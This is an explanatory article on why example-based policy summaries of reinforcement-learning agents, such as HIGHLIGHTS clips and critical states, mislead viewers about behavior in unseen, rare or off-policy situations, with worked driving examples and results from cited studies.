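# Why example-based policy summaries mislead about behavior outside the examples shown

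## What is a policy summary, and what is it meant to tell its reader?

A policy summary is a short set of clips or still situations from an artificial agent's recorded behavior, meant to give a person an idea of how the agent behaves in general. The agents are mostly trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The result is usually a neural network with no readable rules, and nobody can check what it would do in every situation it might meet, so people look at a few chosen examples instead. Even when every clip is accurate, viewers can form false beliefs about situations the clips leave out.

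### The basic terms

Suppose an agent drives a car on a highway. At each moment it receives a *state*: the lane, position and heading of its own car, and the distance and speed of nearby cars. It responds with an *action*, such as turning the wheel slightly or touching the brake. The simulator or the real road then produces a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number its designers set high for forward progress and low for near-collisions. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained similar agents, though theirs could only steer.

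The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *trajectory* is a sequence of consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor. Suppose the driving agent earns 1 point per step of normal driving, loses 100 in a crash that ends the run, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Endless normal driving is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Suppose the truck ahead then brakes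 hard. If the agent keeps its speed, it will drive for two more steps and then crash, so the Q-value of keeping speed is 1 + 0.9 − 81, or about −79. If it brakes, it earns nothing for this step but can drive normally afterwards, so the Q-value of braking is 0.9 × 10, or 9. Real agents usually have only learned estimates of Q-values, which can be wrong.

An *on-policy state* is one that the agent reaches with non-negligible probability when it follows its own policy from the usual starting points. A car that always keeps to the middle of its lane rarely has two wheels on the verge, so the verge is off-policy for that agent, even though a different driver could easily get there. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add unreachable states, which no sequence of actions leads to. *Distribution shift* is a difference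 between the situations in which an agent was trained or recorded and those in which people use it, such as when a car trained on dry roads is used in snow.

### Choosing the clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, formalized the summarization problem as choosing a set T of k trajectories from recorded runs of an agent, where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The number k is a budget that represents the viewer's time and attention. They chose clips over single states because a viewer learns almost nothing from one second of a car's driving. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, also describe the reverse problem of finding the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as coverage of the state space.

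The simplest alternative to a summary is to let people watch the agent for as long as they want. Amir and Amir object that much of what they would see is dull, such as an hour in a traffic jam, and that tired viewers miss the important moments. They compare their approach to the highlight reels that sports scouts use, except that those reels tend to show only successes, while a summary should show the agent in the situations of interest whether it does well or badly.

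That leaves the matter of which situations are of interest. Amir and Amir list several considerations, among them how often a state comes up and how much the chosen states differ from one another, and build their basic algorithm on just one, the *importance* of a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over all actions available in s, so a state has high importance when the agent estimates that the worst action is much worse than the best. The importance is 9 − (−79) = 88 behind the braking truck. It is 1 on an empty road, where touching the brake needlessly loses one point and changes nothing else.

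The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, builds the summary while the agent acts in simulation. At every step it computes the current state's importance, I(s), and keeps the most recent l steps in memory. If the summary has room, the algorithm adds the state. If the summary is full, it adds the state only when its importance exceeds that of the least important state in the summary, which it then removes. A few steps later it saves the clip around the chosen state, so that the viewer sees the approach, the decision and the immediate aftermath. It then ignores new states for a fixed interval to keep clips from overlapping. The clips that remain after the set number of simulations form the summary.

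Amir and Amir tried this on agents that played Mrs. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They ran 50 simulated games per agent and kept 5 clips of 40 steps each, with 10 of the 40 coming after the important state and a gap of 50 steps between clips. A viewer therefore watches 200 steps out of 50 whole games. The clips may not show the five most important moments, because a mildly risky state that enters the list early excludes the steps just after it, even if one of them is much worse.

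If a summary selects states by importance alone, they may all be alike. Five clips of the car braking behind five trucks would fill the summary but show only one skill. For each new state, the variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV finds the most similar state already in the summary, using some measure of distance between states, and replaces it if the new state is more important. A moderately important lane change can then stay in the summary because it isn't compared with the braking scenes. In experiments, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips were better at picking the stronger of two players than people who watched random clips, and the diversity variant helped further when the two players were hard to tell apart.

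### Critical states

In the same year, Huang and colleagues arrived at a similar idea from robotics. They argue that the robot's choice of action hardly matters in most states, so an end-user can ignore those states. She needs to see how it acts in the few *critical states* where the choice matters a great deal. They define critical states in two ways.

The definition based on the policy uses entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the available actions. A state is critical if its entropy falls below a threshold. An agent that would brake or coast with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit; one that would brake 98 times out of 100 has about 0.14. This definition only works if the agent acts at random where its choice matters little. Ordinary training may produce a policy that picks one action with near-certainty everywhere, which makes every state count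 as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness, so that the agent strongly favors one action only where the choice affects the task reward.

The value-based definition is closer to Amir and Amir's. It calls a state critical if the best Q-value exceeds the average Q-value by more than a threshold, meaning that acting at random would turn out much worse than acting well. Using the average instead of the lowest Q-value, as Amir and Amir do, can reorder a summary. Suppose a car has five possible steering angles. In one state, four of them are worth 10 and the fifth, which leads off a bridge, is worth −80. In another state, only one angle is worth 10 and the other four are worth −80. The gap between highest and lowest is 90 in both states, but the gap between highest and average is 18 in the first and 72 in the second. Huang and colleagues found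 the value-based version more reliable in practice, because an agent can collect its randomness bonus through quirks of the simulator.

Each summary in the driving study was drawn from a recording of 10,000 time steps of the policy. The 1,000 most critical states were sorted into ten clusters by the network's internal features, and the summary showed the most critical state from each cluster.

Both rules remain in use. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) names entropy and the Q-value gap as earlier ways to find important states, and *TREX* (2026) still presents HIGHLIGHTS as a way to summarize a policy for people. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula for I(s), multiply it by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, and rank whole runs by the average. They then pick the run with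 the best outcome from the top of that ranking. The resulting summary shows the agent at its best, which differs from what Amir and Amir intended.

Policy summaries are a small part of the research on explaining reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers papers up to 2024, counts 29 works on policy summaries, 13 of which present sequences of behavior and 8 critical states. It counts 88 works that make the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree. Of the 238 papers it places squarely in the field, only 55 tested their method on human users. Newer work has begun to change the format of summaries. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) has a language model write the summary in prose, because people can watch only so many demonstrations. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets users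 ask for clips of the behavior they are curious about.

### What the summaries are for

Amir and colleagues distinguish policy summaries from after-the-fact explanations of single decisions. A summary describes in advance ("ex-ante") how an agent is likely to behave. They expect summaries to help people choose between agents, work alongside one, or decide how much autonomy to give it. Huang and colleagues consider two decisions, whether to use a robot at all and when its supervisor should take over the controls.

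These uses require the viewer to know different things. To choose between two agents, she only needs to rank them. She can rank two drivers correctly without knowing what either would do at a particular junction. In the Pacman study, the correct answer was the agent with the higher average score in the game the clips came from. Decisions about autonomy and taking over are harder because they concern future situations, most of which no clip has shown. For example, someone who lets a car drive alone at night is predicting how it will drive at night.

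Huang and colleagues describe the reasoning they expect from a supervisor, which depends heavily on that prediction. If she does not consider the current state critical, she leaves the car alone. If she considers it critical and the policy also treats it as critical, she can trust the car, since she has already seen and approved what it does in such states. If only she considers it critical, she should take control at once. In their example, a car's critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crosswalk. A passenger notices that they include no pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and gets ready to intervene when one steps into the road.

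The logic is sound if the passenger knows every state that the policy treats as critical, but she has seen only ten of them. If none of the ten shows a pedestrian, the policy may not treat that situation as critical, the clustering may have happened to pick another example, or nobody may have stepped into the road during the recording. Huang and colleagues concede that the user has to generalize correctly from what she saw, and they consider this burden the method's main drawback.

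### From training to inference

Developers train an agent, record its behavior, select examples and show them to a viewer, who then draws conclusions about the agent. Information can be lost in any of the first four steps, and in the fifth the viewer adds assumptions of her own.

Training rewards an agent for its behavior, regardless of the reason for it. If every pedestrian in the simulator uses a crosswalk, an agent that has learned to stop for people gets the same reward as one that has learned to stop only for people on painted stripes, and nothing in their training runs distinguishes the two.

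Recording then produces the *pool*, all the runs from which a summary can draw. The pool's *coverage* is the extent to which it includes the kinds of situation the agent will meet in use. Fifty simulations from the usual starting points contain mostly on-policy states and may include no rare events. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) makes a related point about methods that learn which states matter from previously collected runs: the quality of those runs limits what the methods can reveal about "unseen states". Gaps in coverage can matter even close to the recorded states. Witty and colleagues found that trained networks made poor decisions in states only slightly different from on-policy ones, although nobody had chosen those states to make the networks fail.

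Selection discards nearly all of the pool. A longer summary or a different selection rule can recover discarded scenes, but not scenes the pool never contained. Selection also removes information about frequency. Five narrow escapes look the same whether the agent has one in every game or had only these five in fifty games, and Amir and Amir themselves say that a summary should convey how likely its situations are.

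The clips translate the agent's input into something a person can watch. The Pacman agents chose their moves based on seven numerical features of the game. Viewers saw an animated maze, and could easily assume the agents noticed things in the picture that those features left out.

The viewer has to infer how the agent behaves in situations the summary doesn't show. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two ways of doing this. In imitation, the viewer matches each new situation to a similar one in the summary and expects the same action. In the other, the viewer infers a goal from the clips and works out what an agent with that goal would do. In their simulations, viewers using one method reconstructed the policy less accurately from a summary built for the other, and their human participants used different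 approaches in different contexts. Suppose two people watch the car brake behind a truck. One concludes that it brakes for trucks, the other that it avoids collisions. The clip is equally compatible with both conclusions, but only the second person expects the car to brake for a deer.

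## How does the way examples are chosen distort the picture?

A summary of a driving agent's recordings can mislead a passenger even if the recordings contain everything she would want to see, including several encounters with cyclists. The rule for selecting scenes may leave out the cyclists or fill the summary with scenes that rarely happen.

### Dangers the agent does not recognize

The importance score I(s) is the difference between the agent's own highest and lowest Q-value estimates for a state. For example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that can brake, continue or swerve. The agent has learned about pedestrians, and it estimates a value of 10 for braking, −50 for continuing and −5 for swerving. The state's importance is 10 − (−50) = 60, which is high enough for most summaries to include it, and the clip shows the car braking.

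Later a cyclist crosses at the same distance. The agent has not learned that cyclists matter, and it estimates 9.5 for braking, 10 for continuing and 9 for swerving, so it continues. The importance of this state is 10 − 9 = 1, no more than that of an empty road, so the summary leaves it out. But the true value of continuing is −50. If the other two estimates are right, the true gap is 9.5 − (−50) = 59.5, and the state belongs in the summary alongside the one with the pedestrian.

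The wrong estimate that causes the collision also keeps it out of the summary. The selection rule tends to drop clips of decisions in which the agent misjudged the danger, whereas dropping clips at random would remove good and bad decisions alike. The crash itself doesn't get the clip selected either, because once a collision is unavoidable, all three actions are about equally bad and the gap between their values is small again.

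Changing the formula for choosing examples helps little. Huang and colleagues subtract the average Q-value from the highest. Amitai and Amir (2022) used the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values to build the HIGHLIGHTS summaries in *I Don't Think So*, a study of how to compare two agents.

| Values used | Brake | Continue | Swerve | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Highest minus second |
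|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, agent's estimates | 10 | −50 | −5 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Cyclist, agent's estimates | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cyclist, true values | 9.5 | −50 | 9 | 59.5 | 20 | 0.5 |

All three formulas fail to select the cyclist case when they use the agent's estimates. The last one would miss it even with perfect values, because braking and swerving are both safe and have nearly equal values.

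Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents may not recognize states that people would consider important, and they suspect that this affected their own results. Viewers clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips to random ones only for the best-trained of the three Pacman players. Amir and Amir suggest, as one possible explanation, that the other two had less accurate Q-values.

They propose not relying on a single agent's estimate of importance, for instance by averaging the scores of several agents. If two other driving agents give the cyclist scores of 55 and 58, the average of the three is 38 and the clip has a good chance of being included in the summary. Pooling works only if the other agents learned something different. Three agents trained in the same simulator, where hitting a cyclist carried no penalty, would all score the state near 1.

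Amir and Amir also suggest using the variance of the Q-values, or regret, which is the reward an action gives up compared with the best one available. They were addressing a different problem, which is that a score based on the worst action makes little sense when there are many actions and the agent would never consider the worst. Neither measure would pick out the cyclist if it were calculated from the same estimates. The variance is about 0.2 for the cyclist, compared with 650 for the pedestrian, and the agent's own estimates give continuing a regret of zero. Regret would reveal the mistake only if the values came from another source, such as a record of what actually happened.

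Amitai and Amir tried something close to pooling, with two agents. They run one agent and ask at every step what the other would do. Where the two disagree, they let each continue for a few steps, then score each end state by adding both agents' valuations of it. The larger the difference between the two scores, the higher the disagreement ranks. Comparing a car that brakes for cyclists with one that doesn't would expose the second car's failure, but if neither brakes, there is no disagreement to show. In the video game Frogger, viewers of these summaries identified the better of two agents more often than viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries did, in all three pairings.

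### How far the score misses in practice

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such scores track the real stakes. They stopped a simulation at some moment, replaced the agent's next n actions with random ones, and then let the agent continue. They repeated this many times and called the average loss of reward the "true criticality" of the moment. They then compared it with a score that can be computed quickly from the agent's network. For one type of agent, this score was the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For another, it was the gap between the highest and lowest log probabilities of the actions.

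The relationship was noisy and weak in the two games tested, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. Skill did not guarantee a good score either. One Pong agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of 21, yet its network still seemed to underrate a range of situations. Earlier evaluations could easily have missed this because most of them disturbed the agent in high-scoring states and checked whether its reward fell, which reveals false alarms but usually not missed dangers.

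In Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues also looked at the step just before the agent's destruction. That step scored in the top 5% in 47% of cases for the agent scored by action probabilities, and in 22% for the agent scored by Q-values. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, so an agent's estimates often do signal danger even when it is about to choose badly. Grushin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having met similar scenes and learned that the stakes there are high. But most of the deaths fell outside the top 5%, and a summary of five clips is far more selective than that. Not all of these deaths should be counted as misses, because some of the agents could probably no longer avoid destruction one step before it happened, which makes a low score correct.

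Even true criticality would not pick out the situation with the cyclist. The car's own choice is worth −50, and a random choice among the three actions is worth −10.5 on average, so replacing the car's choice with a random one improves the outcome. Grushin and colleagues point out that their measure is low wherever the agent's own actions cause the disaster. They considered comparing against an optimal policy instead, but set the idea aside because finding one can be intractable.

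### Noticing what is missing

Huang and colleagues would call the cyclist example a *false-negative critical state*, one that a person considers critical but the policy does not treat as critical. Their example is a car that hasn't learned that it is critical to stop at a red light. They distinguish this from two other errors. In a false positive, the policy treats a harmless state as critical, as when a car brakes immediately even though the vehicle ahead is still far away. In an incorrect action, the policy correctly treats the state as critical but takes the wrong action.

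A viewer can catch a false positive or an incorrect action by watching the clip, but a false negative produces no clip. To detect one, she has to list dangerous situations herself and check which ones the summary leaves out.

Checking for missing situations is feasible when the list of situations is short. For a study with Pong, Huang and colleagues constructed a set of critical states that included none in which the paddle must immediately move up to meet the ball. Someone who knows the game can see that half of it is missing, although viewers in that study reacted much more strongly to a visible wrong action. A driver's list would include red lights, cyclists, ambulances, level crossings, children behind parked vans and much more. Ten clips would leave most of the list unchecked even if the car handled every item perfectly, so she can infer very little from a missing item.

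### How often things happen

Selection also changes how common a situation appears to be. Suppose emergencies take up one in every 500 steps of the recorded driving. Five moments picked at random will include an emergency only about 1% of the time, so the viewer will usually see a car on quiet roads. If the five moments are instead picked by importance from the same recordings, they may all be emergencies, and the viewer will see a car that has one near-miss after another.

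Showing only the first few clips biases a summary toward the start of the game. Amir and Amir included this method in their Pacman study because it resembles watching an agent until time runs out. The odds that a viewer chose the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Opening clips misled viewers most in what should have been the easiest comparison, between players who averaged 3,826 and 2,262 points. Amir and Amir think the stronger player took more risks early in the game. One viewer wrote that this player's risky turns would end its game first.

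*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) compared eleven ways of choosing clips. The researchers trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. One agent played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and the third had such a large penalty for drowning that it never got across the river. The 77 viewers in the analysis judged how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. The researchers then scored the difference between the agents' relative ratings and their actual relative performance from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).

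| Clips shown | Error about skill | Error about need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Four of frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four of rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two frequent, two rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Four of the least favorable situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Clips of frequent situations helped viewers judge which agents could get furthest but misled them about which ones needed help. Clips of rare situations did the reverse. The study covered only three agents and one game, so the exact numbers are weak evidence, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to noise. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single rule for choosing clips gave a correct picture of every agent.

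Some of the lost information is easy to put back as numbers, and one suggestion is to add measures of overall performance to the clips. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model that has to revise a policy receives the run with the median reward, together with counts of successes and failures over all the runs. The prose summaries of Admoni and colleagues draw on a log of 50 whole episodes, so they can state that an agent usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, which no set of five clips could establish.

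### What a diversity rule repairs

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the importance score to two kinds of Pacman task. The important states had Pacman right next to the food in the eating task and close to a ghost in the hunting task. A diversity rule fixes such repetition, and in Amir and Amir's second experiment it roughly quadrupled the odds of telling the two weakest players apart. Viewers often mentioned a clip in which the weaker of the two got eaten, so a summary built on the agent's own estimates can show failures.

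Selecting for diversity can't recover a state that the score has already excluded. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would probably compare the cyclist state with the pedestrian state, the most similar one in the summary, and leave the cyclist out because it scores 1 against the pedestrian's 60. Huang and colleagues use clustering, but only after removing all but the top-scoring 10% of states.

A summary chosen for variety also depends on how variety is measured. Sequeira and Gervasio used the game score at the moment of each clip, which spreads the clips over early and late stages of play but doesn't guarantee that they show different kinds of danger. In a highway simulator, Amitai and Amir rewarded one agent for keeping its distance from other cars. By coincidence, every clip in its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed it in the bottom lane. Viewers did badly when asked to compare it with an agent that was rewarded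 for driving in that lane. Choosing clips from different lanes would have prevented this, but someone would have had to think of lanes beforehand.

Varied examples also don't show how often each kind of situation occurs. In the Frogger study, the most varied summary, which had one clip of each kind, did poorly. Half of its clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was unsure what to do, and Sequeira and Gervasio think this led viewers to underestimate the agents.

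### Choosing clips to find faults

One could reply that a summary need not be representative. A mechanic diagnosing a faulty car has little use for an hour of normal driving. If the purpose is to find faults, the viewer needs a selection that shows only emergencies.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives good evidence that the choice of examples affects how well people judge a policy. Participants corrected an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a new policy, which could be better or worse than the old one, and most participants had to accept or reject it. Some saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, and others saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was worse overall, 72.7% of choices were right on the board with the largest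 score difference, compared with 42.0%, which is below chance, on the board participants had just corrected.

The researchers in that study ran both policies and selected examples by the game's real score. They didn't use either policy's estimates, so a failure could be selected even if those estimates missed it. Similarly, if the car's developers ranked the recordings by actual collisions and near-collisions, the one with the cyclist would come first.

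The way examples are chosen also limits which questions they can answer. One clip of a car hitting a cyclist proves that it can happen, however the developers found the clip, but it doesn't show how often it happens. It also may not settle which of two policies is better. If a new policy does slightly better on 17 boards and far worse on one, the board with the largest difference shows only the exception. Solomon and colleagues warn that their way of picking boards may not carry over to other environments. Viewers also have to know that they are watching the worst cases, or they will take them for ordinary driving.

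## Which situations can no selection from recorded runs show?

Better rules for choosing clips can fix many of these faults, but they can't add scenes that were never recorded. Some missing scenes involve unusual conditions, such as ice, and others involve ordinary driving.

### Different agents with the same summary

A selection rule chooses clips using only a pool of recorded runs and scores, such as importance, for the states in it. If two agents have the same recorded runs and the same scores, any such rule gives them the same summary, however differently they act outside the pool. This is true even if the summary shows the entire pool. If the rule involves chance, the summaries may differ, but any given set of clips is as likely for one agent as for the other.

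The condition about scores matters more for some rules than for others. Entropy depends only on an agent's action probabilities in the recorded state, so two agents with the same probabilities there have the same score. The true Q-value of steering off the road also depends on what the car would do after leaving it. If both agents' Q-value estimates were accurate, a difference in how they drive on the verge could give them different scores on the road, and so change which clips the rule picks. Viewers would still see only clips of the road and could not trace the choice of clips back to the verge.

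Recordings can leave most of a policy's choices unknown. Consider an agent on a grid of 10 by 10 cells that can move up, down, left or right. It always starts in the bottom left corner, walks nine cells right and then nine cells up, and finishes in the top right corner, so every recording shows the same 19 cells. A deterministic policy also assigns one of four actions to each of the other 81 cells, and the recordings don't constrain any of those choices. As a result, 4^81, or about 6 × 10^48, policies fit every recording. One of them would take the agent to the goal from any cell, while another would send it into the nearest wall whenever it was placed off its usual route. Even if the recordings covered all but ten cells, about a million policies would fit.

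A similar result exists for imitation learning, in which a program tries to match an expert's performance from recordings, without seeing any rewards. The program is like a viewer with perfect memory who has watched the whole pool. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that for every learning method there is some environment and expert for which the learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times |S|H²/N. Here |S| is the number of states, H the length of a run and N the number of runs. The learner has no information about what the expert would do in a state that no run visited, and one bad guess can spoil the rest of the run. Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action can reduce the shortfall, but a term of order |S|H/N remains.

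These are worst cases, in environments that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed for the proof. They also assume that the learner starts where the expert did, so an unvisited state hurts the learner's performance only if that state comes up in ordinary use.

### Rare events in ordinary use

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car in 1% of its trips. If the developers record 50 trips, the number of games Amir and Amir simulated for each agent, the chance that none includes an ambulance is 0.99^50, or about 60%. With 100 trips the chance is still 37%, and it falls to 5% at about 300 trips.

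Many kinds of rare event happen on roads. If there are twenty kinds, each occurring independently in 1% of trips, then on average 12 of them will be missing from the 50 recordings. Even if the roads and the weather stay the same, the chance that the car's next trip includes at least one of the missing kinds is about 11%.

Recording more runs gradually closes this gap, except for situations that never occur in any run because of how the agent behaves or how every run starts.

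### Off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues studied this problem by testing agents in on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states. The 81 unvisited cells of the grid are off-policy because a different policy could reach them. Driving on a flat tire is unreachable in training if every simulated trip begins with sound tires and the tires never lose air, though it can happen on a real road.

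For each group of states, Witty and colleagues check whether an agent's estimate of future reward is close to the reward it gets, and whether that reward is close to the best possible. They call good performance in on-policy states "repetition" and point out that much research tests only this. They call good performance in off-policy states "interpolation". An agent that only stores a value for each state in a table could achieve it if it had visited every reachable state in training. They therefore consider unreachable states the real test of generalization.

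They tried this on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along a grid of tracks while avoiding five enemies. The player earns reward the first time it covers each segment of track. The game is deterministic and always starts the same way, so an agent that always takes its highest-valued action plays the same game every time, and fifty recordings of it would be identical.

To produce off-policy states, Witty and colleagues let an agent play for between 100 and 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions. They also had agents take over games at points that other trained agents or human players had reached. To produce unreachable states, they used a purpose-built version of the game that let them change one thing before play began. For comparison, they trained a separate agent on each kind of change.

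| Change before the game starts | Reward of an agent trained on that change, as a share of the normal agent's reward in the normal game |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| One enemy moved up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four line segments already filled in | 77% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |

The agent trained on the normal game did worst when some segments were already filled in or when it started in a random place. It mostly stood still and often covered no segments before the game ended. The comparison agents earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward under those conditions, so the altered games were still playable. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though the agent had less left to do. The test with fewer enemies is weaker evidence, because even the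 agent trained for it did badly.

The agent's own value estimates did not indicate a problem. In the normal game, their errors were small and went in both directions, but the agent consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states.

Agents that began every training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent when they started from human positions or played altered games. Longer training raised reward in the normal game but slightly lowered it in these other conditions.

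### What later work has found

Witty and colleagues studied one game and one family of networks in 2018, and agents have improved a great deal since. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on many Atari games and several newer learning methods. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars were stopped. About 130 people practiced an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They scored clearly higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep networks, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. It still beat expert humans on average across a wider set of altered games.

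In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and trained agents learn to use the opponent's position to work out where the ball is. They fail if the opponent stands still after returning the ball. In ordinary recordings the opponent never does that, so an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent can produce the same clips.

Robots have shown the same weakness. In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with over 90% success in the usual tests fell to 0% when objects, starting positions, instructions or surroundings changed. Some still made grasping motions when the target had been replaced with an irrelevant item. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut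 success from 95% to below 30%.

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) attribute these failures to training recordings that show each task 50 times in almost the same layout. They generated about 130,000 new training runs with the furniture and objects in random places, and gave their model a separate list of object positions. The model succeeded in 55% of tests with moved objects or changed tasks, compared with at most 11% for six earlier models. The new training runs had not varied the objects' appearance, and the model did worst in one of the tests that changed it.

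Training for one kind of change doesn't reliably help with others. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared standard learning methods with methods designed for robustness across 273 kinds and degrees of disturbance. The robust methods did better on average, but their lead fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. When several changes occurred together, the strongest methods earned less than half their normal score. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks researchers to name the changes they tested whenever they call an agent robust.

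### Networks are not arbitrary policies

The 6 × 10^48 policies aren't equally plausible, though the count weights them equally. Almost all of them assign an unrelated action to every cell, and no ordinary training process would produce them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, which a short program could generate, and that real problems tend to have simple patterns too. If they are right, someone who sees the car brake smoothly behind trucks at 40 and 60 kilometers an hour can reasonably expect it to do the same at 50.

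Recordings can support some predictions about situations they don't show, if we assume that the system follows a simple pattern. People could hardly use any trained system without assuming something like this. But the assumption narrows down the possibilities only when a single simple pattern fits the recordings, and often several do.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the center. In training, each starting point has its own background color. On the best routes, "move toward the center" and "choose the move that goes with this color" produce the same moves, and both rules are simple. Against a white background, only the rule about the center still works. If the agent also explores the other ends of the cross during training, it sees each color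 in several positions, and color no longer predicts the right move. Weltevrede and colleagues found that such exploration improved performance in unfamiliar settings, especially when the agent also learned accurate values for the extra states. Recordings of the trained agent taking the best routes look the same whether or not it explored this way.

Simple behavior can also be wrong. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), a network's output often approaches a constant as its input moves further from the training data. That constant is roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a car that has mostly driven on open roads, that guess may be to keep going straight.

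Viewers also don't always know which situations count as close to the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy on a task that involved inserting a battery into a computer mouse. Their strongest blur changed the camera image by only 13% but cut performance to about a third. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

Even a fixed training procedure doesn't determine how a network generalizes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, which fixes a program's random choices. The networks did equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but performed differently on tests designed to resemble practical use. This happened in every application they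 studied, from medical imaging to language processing, though all were prediction tasks without an agent that acts.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks on the same expert decisions with different random seeds. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state an agent can reach, to find the networks that visited exactly the same states and took the same actions there. Some of these networks relied on different features of their input. When the environment changed, combining their decisions could work better than using any one of them, so they no longer all acted alike. From the original starting points, though, they would all have produced the same recordings, apart from chance events in the environment.

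But varied training data may remove much of the divergence that D'Amour and colleagues found, although networks that agree with one another can still all be wrong. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of prediction tasks with realistic changes between training and use, provides training data from several sources for each task, such as different hospitals. Excluding two datasets with noisier measurements, results varied between training runs by 2.6 percentage points on unfamiliar data and 2.0 on familiar data.

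Viewers can reasonably expect some agents to generalize smoothly, but not others. The difference depends largely on how the agents were trained and what else they were tested on, and the clips show neither.

### Quality scores with the same blind spot

One way to test a summary is to see whether someone who has watched it can predict the agent's actions in states it left out. The result depends on where those states come from. In two small games, Lage and colleagues used every remaining state, which makes the test demanding because it includes states the agent would never reach. They couldn't do that in a simulator of HIV treatment, so they took the test states from five simulated treatments of 200 steps each.

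Larger environments usually require the second choice. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, wanted summaries that would help a person decide when to take over from a self-driving car. They recorded the car's runs in a highway simulator and searched for the best set to show. To score each candidate set, they trained a small model on it to predict the car's actions, then averaged the log-probabilities the model assigned to the car's actions in held-out runs.

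Holding out some runs is good statistical practice, since a summary shouldn't get credit for reproducing its own examples. But the held-out runs come from the same agent in the same simulator, so they miss the same situations. By the identical-summary argument, two agents that match in both sets of recordings get the same score for every candidate summary, whatever they do elsewhere.

Menkes and colleagues tested their method on 160 people, using a car that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. People who saw a high-scoring summary of five runs were better at choosing when to take over than those who saw a low-scoring one. This is good evidence that the score helps people find faults that the recordings contain. But if the car had never entered the leftmost lane during recording, its bad driving there could not have affected any score.

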